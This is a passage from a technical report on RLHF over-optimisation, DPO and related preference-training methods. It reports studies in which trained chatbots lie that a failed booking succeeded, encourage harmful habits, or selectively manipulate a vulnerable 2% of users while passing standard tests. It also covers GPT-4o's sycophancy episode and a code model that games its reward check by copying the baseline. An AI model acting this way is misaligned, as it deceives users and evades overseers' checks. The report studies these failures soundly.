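
### When a fresh label teaches nothing

A comparison can lower an exploit's score only if an answer with the exploit loses to one without it. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers contain the exploit, and people compare two independent answers to each prompt. The chance that exactly one contains it is $2p(1-p)$.

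| Answers with the exploit | Pairs with exactly one | Expected number in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 500 |
| 99% | 1.98% | 20 |

A rare exploit will usually go undetected in a round of 1,000 labels. PPO may then spread it to most of the policy's answers before the next round, when labelers would mostly be comparing two nonsensical answers. Pairing each new answer with one from the supervised model would avoid this, and may explain why Tang and colleagues got better results from pairs that included a supervised answer.

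Shorter rounds also help, because an exploit has less time to spread between one set of labels and the next.

### Updating after every 64 choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind took this much further in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a supervised version of Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model, and compared four algorithms. Each algorithm could use up to 200,000 training prompts, with one choice between two answers per prompt.

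| Algorithm | Source of the compared answers | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Supervised model | Trained on all choices, then frozen |
| Periodic | Newest policy, replaced every 25,600 choices | Retrained from its starting point each time |
| Online | Current policy | Updated after every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Current policy, with the pair chosen to be informative | Updated after every 64 choices |

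The information-directed algorithm adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting parameters. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and each network predicts which answer would win in every possible pair. The algorithm then requests a label for the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, it picked "positive" against "Neutral". A label for the least informative pair, "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", would reveal almost nothing.

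With fewer than 20,000 choices, this algorithm matched offline training on 200,000, measured by how often each policy's answers beat the supervised model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. The periodic and simpler online algorithms also did better than offline training.

### Why online runs "tank"

Fresh labels alone didn't keep training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank", meaning their performance drops after some number of batches. Developers can return to an earlier version of the model or lower the learning rate, but in the team's tests both remedies gave worse results than its own method, which adds a small positive constant ε to the learning signal.

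If $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that answer $Y$ beats answer $Y'$, the update for $Y$ is

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi(Y) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where the KL term, summed over the answer's tokens, pulls the policy towards a running average of its own parameters. Because that average moves, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the supervised model.

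The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If $p$ is 0.6, the better answer gets a signal of 0.1 and the worse one gets −0.1. Adding a made-up ε of 0.02 changes these to 0.12 and −0.08. If $p$ is 0.51, with the same ε, both signals are positive, at 0.03 and 0.01, so two almost equally good answers both become more likely.

The paper shows that the constant works but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a positive constant weakens downward updates, which would otherwise come to outweigh upward ones. An update changes a token's logit in proportion to $1-\pi(y)$, so upward updates shrink as the token's probability approaches 1 and downward updates grow as it approaches 0.

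The way the answers are sampled suggests another reason. The policy draws each token only from the five most probable ones. Call this set $S$ and its total probability $\pi(S)$. For randomly drawn answers, the average effect of the constant at one position is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{y\in S}\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(S)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\pi(S)}{\pi(S)} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\nabla\log\pi(S).$$

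The constant therefore raises the total probability of the top five tokens, reclaiming probability that has shifted to tokens the policy never samples. Without the constant, truncated sampling can hide this shift, as the "boil" and "heat" example showed. If the policy sampled from its full distribution, $\pi(S)$ would always be 1 and the constant would have no effect on average.

The constant doesn't correct the reward model's scores, so its success suggests that the main problem in these runs was an unstable optimiser. But the published comparison tracks win rates, not the reward model's scores, so over-optimisation may also have contributed.

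### The thousandfold gain is a projection

In these experiments, a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, replaced human labellers. It made all the choices during training and then judged the results. If this simulator overrates some kind of answer, the policy gets good labels for writing it and a higher win rate afterwards. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm learns the simulator's preferences quickly, but they can't show whether people would prefer the final policy.

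Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline labels. They fitted a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each algorithm. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels that would match a given number of online ones:

$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{on}}}{a_{\text{on}}}\right)^{b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}}.$$

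The training set had 200,000 prompts, so the projection extends the online curve by a factor of 5 and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. The projection is also very sensitive to the exponents. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and a gain of 1,000 at a million imply that $b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}$ is about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230.

The measured tenfold gain is much better supported, though outsiders can't easily check it because the paper isn't meant to give enough detail to reproduce the runs.

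### Can a reward model update itself?

Even 20,000 labels take time to collect, so some researchers have tried to update the reward model without any. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SAVE, in which the reward model learns from its own scores. An extra output estimates the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. The policy writes 16 answers, and the reward model scores them. Answers that score well above the estimate become good examples, those that score well below it become bad ones, and training pushes the two groups further apart.

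The researchers started with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and measured its accuracy on six standard tests. These are the averages with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial reward model | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| Always treating the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest | 76.1% |
| Using the group's actual average instead of the learned estimate | 68.6% |
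| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 77.3% |

The reward model improved only slightly, but the improvement carried over to policies. With the improved reward model, a new policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. Language models judged the answers, and there was no human evaluation.

Using the group's actual average worked poorly, which shows how easily such a loop can go wrong. In one example from the paper, the policy gave the topic of a passage as "Color cinematography" and as "Color motion-picture photography". Both answers are correct, and they scored 7.469 and 7.719. The learned estimate was 5.375, so SAVE treats both as good. Comparing them with their average, 7.594, would make the first answer a bad example. Unless all the scores are equal, some answers always fall below the average, even when every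 answer is right.

SAVE uses no outside information that could reverse a confident mistake. Suppose the estimate for the kettle question is 3 and the reward model scores the vinegar nonsense at 8. SAVE filters out answers that score close to the estimate, so it keeps this one and labels it good. If it is the only good example in the group, its loss is $-\log\sigma(5) \approx 0.007$, and training barely changes the score. If the nonsense scored only 1.2 points above the estimate, the loss would be about 0.26, and training would raise its score.

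Wang, Wu and colleagues argue theoretically that the policy helps by finding answers on which the reward model is wrong. Their argument assumes that the reward model's loss rises as those errors grow. The vinegar example violates this assumption because the largest error has almost no loss.

In these experiments, the reward model's earlier training on preference data gave it a good start, and its parameters changed very slowly over only 320 steps. Both would limit drift, but only the labelled tests could detect it, and they showed that one variant had lost more than 7 points. A longer run would need new outside labels to detect drift, preferably on the latest policy's answers.

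### Labels become noisier and the target moves

Human labels bring in outside information, but they become less reliable when the two answers being compared are similar. Touvron and colleagues asked labellers to say how much better the preferred answer was. On their helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model's ranking matched the labellers' 80.7% of the time when one answer was "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. Labellers also agreed with one another less on similar answers.

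Such close pairs become more common as a policy improves or loses variety. If five labellers judge a pair independently and each has an 80% chance of being right, their majority verdict is right about 94% of the time. If the answers are so close that each labeller has only a 55% chance, it takes roughly 250 labellers to match that. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy, but there is less to learn from once such differences are rare.

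Each new reward model also changes the policy's training objective. In the three-answer example with β at 1, the overrated glitch made up 20% of the ideal policy's answers. If retraining kept the scores in the same order but spread them out by 43%, the glitch's share would rise to 87%, the same share as when β fell to 0.7. Touvron and colleagues rescaled their combined scores to a standard range before applying the KL penalty, partly to keep the scores and the penalty in balance.

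This sensitivity means that repeated rounds may never settle. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if it wouldn't change after developers optimised a policy against it and retrained it on that policy's answers. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers. PPO doesn't generally meet this condition. Developers can still get good results by stopping after a few rounds, but they can't assume that more rounds will remove the remaining errors.

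### When people reward the wrong answer

Fresh comparisons correct a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text. They don't help if people prefer the worse answer, because the reward model can then predict every label correctly and still train the policy to give worse answers.

Persuasive writing is one way this happens. A labeller with a few minutes to check a long answer may accept a false claim because the argument sounds convincing. In a 2024 study with human raters, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make models mislead their raters on factual and coding questions, according to Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. More labels from the same raters would reinforce such answers.

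Users' own reactions can also reward the wrong answer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

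OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the effect. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the causes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI released a few days earlier, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

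A modest change in the weights can be enough. Suppose the primary reward prefers a frank answer by 1 point and users' ratings prefer a flattering one by 2 points. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. (OpenAI has not published its real weights.)

OpenAI's release checks missed the problem. They included no test for sycophancy, and the other automatic evaluations looked good. OpenAI also tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

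GPT-4o's answers were still fluent, and the ratings came from real people using recent versions of the model. As this report uses the term, this was over-optimisation, and at least part of the error was in the feedback itself.

### Training on users who can be manipulated

Williams and colleagues had already shown how severe this problem could become. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations with users simulated by other language models. Their method had no separate reward model, but they expect the same problem with any optimiser because the feedback causes it. An early test with a different algorithm gave similar results.

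In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, simulated users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage those habits.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the second scenario respond well to such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the background information in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The training objective is to find the best answer to each prompt separately, so an answer that pleases a small group doesn't have to please anyone else. The group's size affects how quickly the policy learns about it, but not which answer earns the most reward.

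Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The 2% model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't differ from the original model's.

The usual safeguards gave mixed results. Adding safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking scenario, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter missed this subtler tactic, which still earned good ratings.

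None of these users were real, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that manipulation would earn reward. The results show what training can do when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would reward them. Paid labellers are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. They are less protected when they chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

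## Do methods without PPO or without a reward model avoid the problem?

Many developers have replaced PPO, and some have also stopped using a learned reward model. These changes remove several causes of failure, but the resulting policies can still over-optimise or collapse.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

The best-known alternative to PPO is DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

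$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

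The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of the reward model's score, and researchers call it the implicit reward.

DPO trains without a separate reward model, a value model or sampling, so bad value estimates and mismatches between sampling and training software can't destabilise it. It still uses a reference model, a fixed set of preference pairs and β. With β at 0.1, the policy has to increase the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000 before the implicit reward predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, a factor of about 7 is enough. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, as in PPO.

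Like reward-model training, DPO gives less weight to pairs that are already ranked correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Without the weighting, the policy can keep improving its objective by pushing the rejected response's probability closer to zero.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the data set. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

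For DPO and SLiC, the usual training measurements (the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs) were not closely related to the quality of the summaries, so they were little help in detecting a decline.

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. DPO's loss always falls a little further when the gap between the two implicit rewards widens. IPO's loss sets a target for the gap and rises if the gap exceeds it, so training puts less pressure on the policy to keep changing.

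### Where the lost probability goes

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses the same probability, and β is 0.1.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | All other text | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.616 |
| Policy B | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.616 |

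Both policies make the preferred response five times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But policy B writes the preferred response half as often as before and has moved probability to text that nobody compared.

A fall in the probability of the preferred responses isn't always a bad sign. Developers often train the reference model on these responses, so almost any change to the policy makes them less likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, win rates at first improved as their probability fell, and declined only later.

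The danger depends on which responses gain probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that probability can shift to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe. This happens mainly when the two responses in a pair are similar. If both are refusals, making the worse one less likely presumably also makes refusals in general less likely. Removing the pairs whose responses were most similar prevented the problem.

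Later work finds the same weakness as these 2024 results. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed that when both responses in a pair lose probability, it moves to text outside the data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that responses that are already very likely can gain probability, and warns that these may be repetitive. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both responses in a pair could become less likely in a 410-million-parameter model even as the gap between them improved.

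### Llama 3 and the end of an answer

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in Meta's DPO training, special formatting tokens, including the ones that end a response, could make the policy repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that this happens because the tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time.

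Meta excluded the formatting tokens from the loss. It also added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability. If we apply this term to the table without adjusting for length, it adds 0.14 to policy A's loss and 0.60 to policy B's, so training now favours A.

Both remedies were still in use in 2025, for example in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes an extra round of DPO to fix formatting errors. The preference pairs had identical reasoning but different formatting, and the loss covered only the formatting so that training wouldn't suppress good reasoning.

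DPO can also damage other abilities while fixing a fault. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) found that it can reduce repetition. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), DPO reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%, but the model's accuracy on 300 mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and its average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens.

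### PPO and DPO on the same data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same five preference data sets. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on each data set. The table shows PPO's average lead over DPO, in points, across 11 benchmarks grouped by skill.

| Skill | PPO's lead |
|---|---|
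| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

The choice of data mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Across 14 data sets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Neither method could correct for people preferring the wrong answers. Training on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

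*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), a newer comparison, found no consistent winner between PPO and DPO. Their average scores were 4.94 and 4.70 on one model family, 6.23 and 6.45 on a second, and 7.37 and 7.39 on a third. On the second family, ORPO, which uses neither a reward model nor a reference model, scored only 2.12, compared with 6.33 before training. Its score fell in all eight skill categories, which looks more like a broken model than one that had learned a specific bad behavior.

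Meta found that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a study of models for statistics, abandoned GRPO because it was unstable and got better results with DPO. These choices may reflect the difficulty of tuning reinforcement learning as much as its best possible results.

### A stable optimiser can still exploit the reward

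Other methods keep the reward model but replace PPO. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of these methods called RPO. DPO uses only which of two responses was preferred, while RPO also uses the size of the difference, by training the gap in implicit reward between the two responses to match the gap in their scores from a reward model.

In the online version, the current policy generates four responses to each prompt and is then immediately trained on them. One variant is equivalent to RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Another, RPO-bwd, first converts the rewards into probabilities, which limits the influence of extreme rewards.

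A 340-billion-parameter reward model provided the ground-truth scores. The table shows how often it scored each policy's answers higher than the supervised model's.

| Method | Source of the reward | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | Pairs labelled by the judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO-bwd, online | The judge's own scores | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO-bwd, online | Reward model trained on the judge's labels | 57.3% | 52.9% |

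Online training worked best when the policy could use the judge's scores directly. With a learned reward model, it barely improved on the supervised model. The policy over-optimised the reward model, whose scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell.

The same study shows that instability is a separate problem from exploiting the reward model. One RLOO run "exploded" partway through, even though it used the judge's own scores. RPO-bwd remained stable in every run but still exploited a weak reward model.

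Tang and colleagues found that online training with a frozen preference model beat offline training on the same labels. Sun and colleagues got the opposite result, which they attribute to the quality of their learned reward model. Their judge is also imperfect, since it is the 340-billion-parameter model that gave high scores to unpunctuated answers in Bukharin and colleagues' attacks. Because the judge both supplied the reward and measured the results, the 85.7% could include exploits that it overrates.

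### When a program checks the answer

When a program checks the result by running tests or comparing it with a known answer, a good check is accurate however far the policy has moved from the reference model. Some developers therefore drop the KL penalty so that the policy can find solutions the reference model would rarely write.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, did this when training a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write fast programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The reward was

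$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{program}}} & \text{if the output is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the running time. A correct program that runs twice as fast as the standard version gets 2.3. The policy wrote a program, saw the results and revised it, for four turns in all. After training, it solved 82% of new tasks, up from 56%, when given 16 attempts of eight turns each.

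Longer training produced repetitive and nonsensical text, which appeared first in the last turn, spread to earlier turns and ended in collapse. The original model always began its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 steps the policy began to write openings such as "Okay Amigos" and "Okay Holy crap". The share of unusual openings started to climb around step 48, an early warning about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared. The reward depended on the program and not on the reasoning, so these openings did not lower it.

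Adding a KL penalty didn't help. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 slowed learning without making the model more stable, and with 0.001 the reward stopped improving. (Shah and colleagues did stabilise their number puzzles with a β of 0.005, so the result doesn't hold for every task.)

A tight limit on the gradient, which shrinks any update above a set size, worked better. The researchers also divided each answer's contribution by a constant. GRPO normally divides it by the answer's length, so each token in a long, bad answer gets only a small penalty. Together, these changes delayed the nonsense until step 100 but did not eliminate it. The final model came from a run of only 40 steps, so stopping early also protected it.

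Since a nonsensical program can't pass the tests, this was probably training collapse. But policies also exploited the check. A smaller model often copied the standard program it was supposed to replace. The copy was correct and ran at the normal speed, so it earned about 1.3 points. If the other 15 answers in a group of 16 earn nothing, GRPO gives the copy an advantage of nearly 4, however small its reward.

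Baronio and colleagues changed the check so that such copies scored zero. The larger model then learned a subtler shortcut, rewriting the easy operations and leaving the slow ones alone, so the researchers tightened the rules again. Unlike an error in a reward model, each loophole had a definite cause, so they could block it with a rule.

### Which failure remains

| Method | Over-optimisation | Training collapse |
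|---|---|---|
| DPO | Remains, through the implicit reward | Avoids PPO's sampling and value-model errors, but can still move probability to bad text |
| Online training with a learned reward model | Remains | Depends on the optimiser |
| Reinforcement learning with a program check | Limited to gaps in the check | Remains |

No program can reliably decide whether a letter of condolence is kind or an explanation is clear. People can, but they can't judge every answer during training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers, and rating them at one minute each would take more than 4,000 hours. A model therefore has to generalise from a limited number of human judgements. That model is either a separate reward model or, in DPO, the policy itself.

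Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training for developers who have a strong reward model or a reliable way to check answers. For developers who instead have enough people to label answers, they recommend offline training on new comparisons in each round. Meta did this for Llama 3, collecting new preferences over six rounds and using mainly the latest ones for DPO. Meta still trained a reward model, which it used to select the best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt for supervised fine-tuning.
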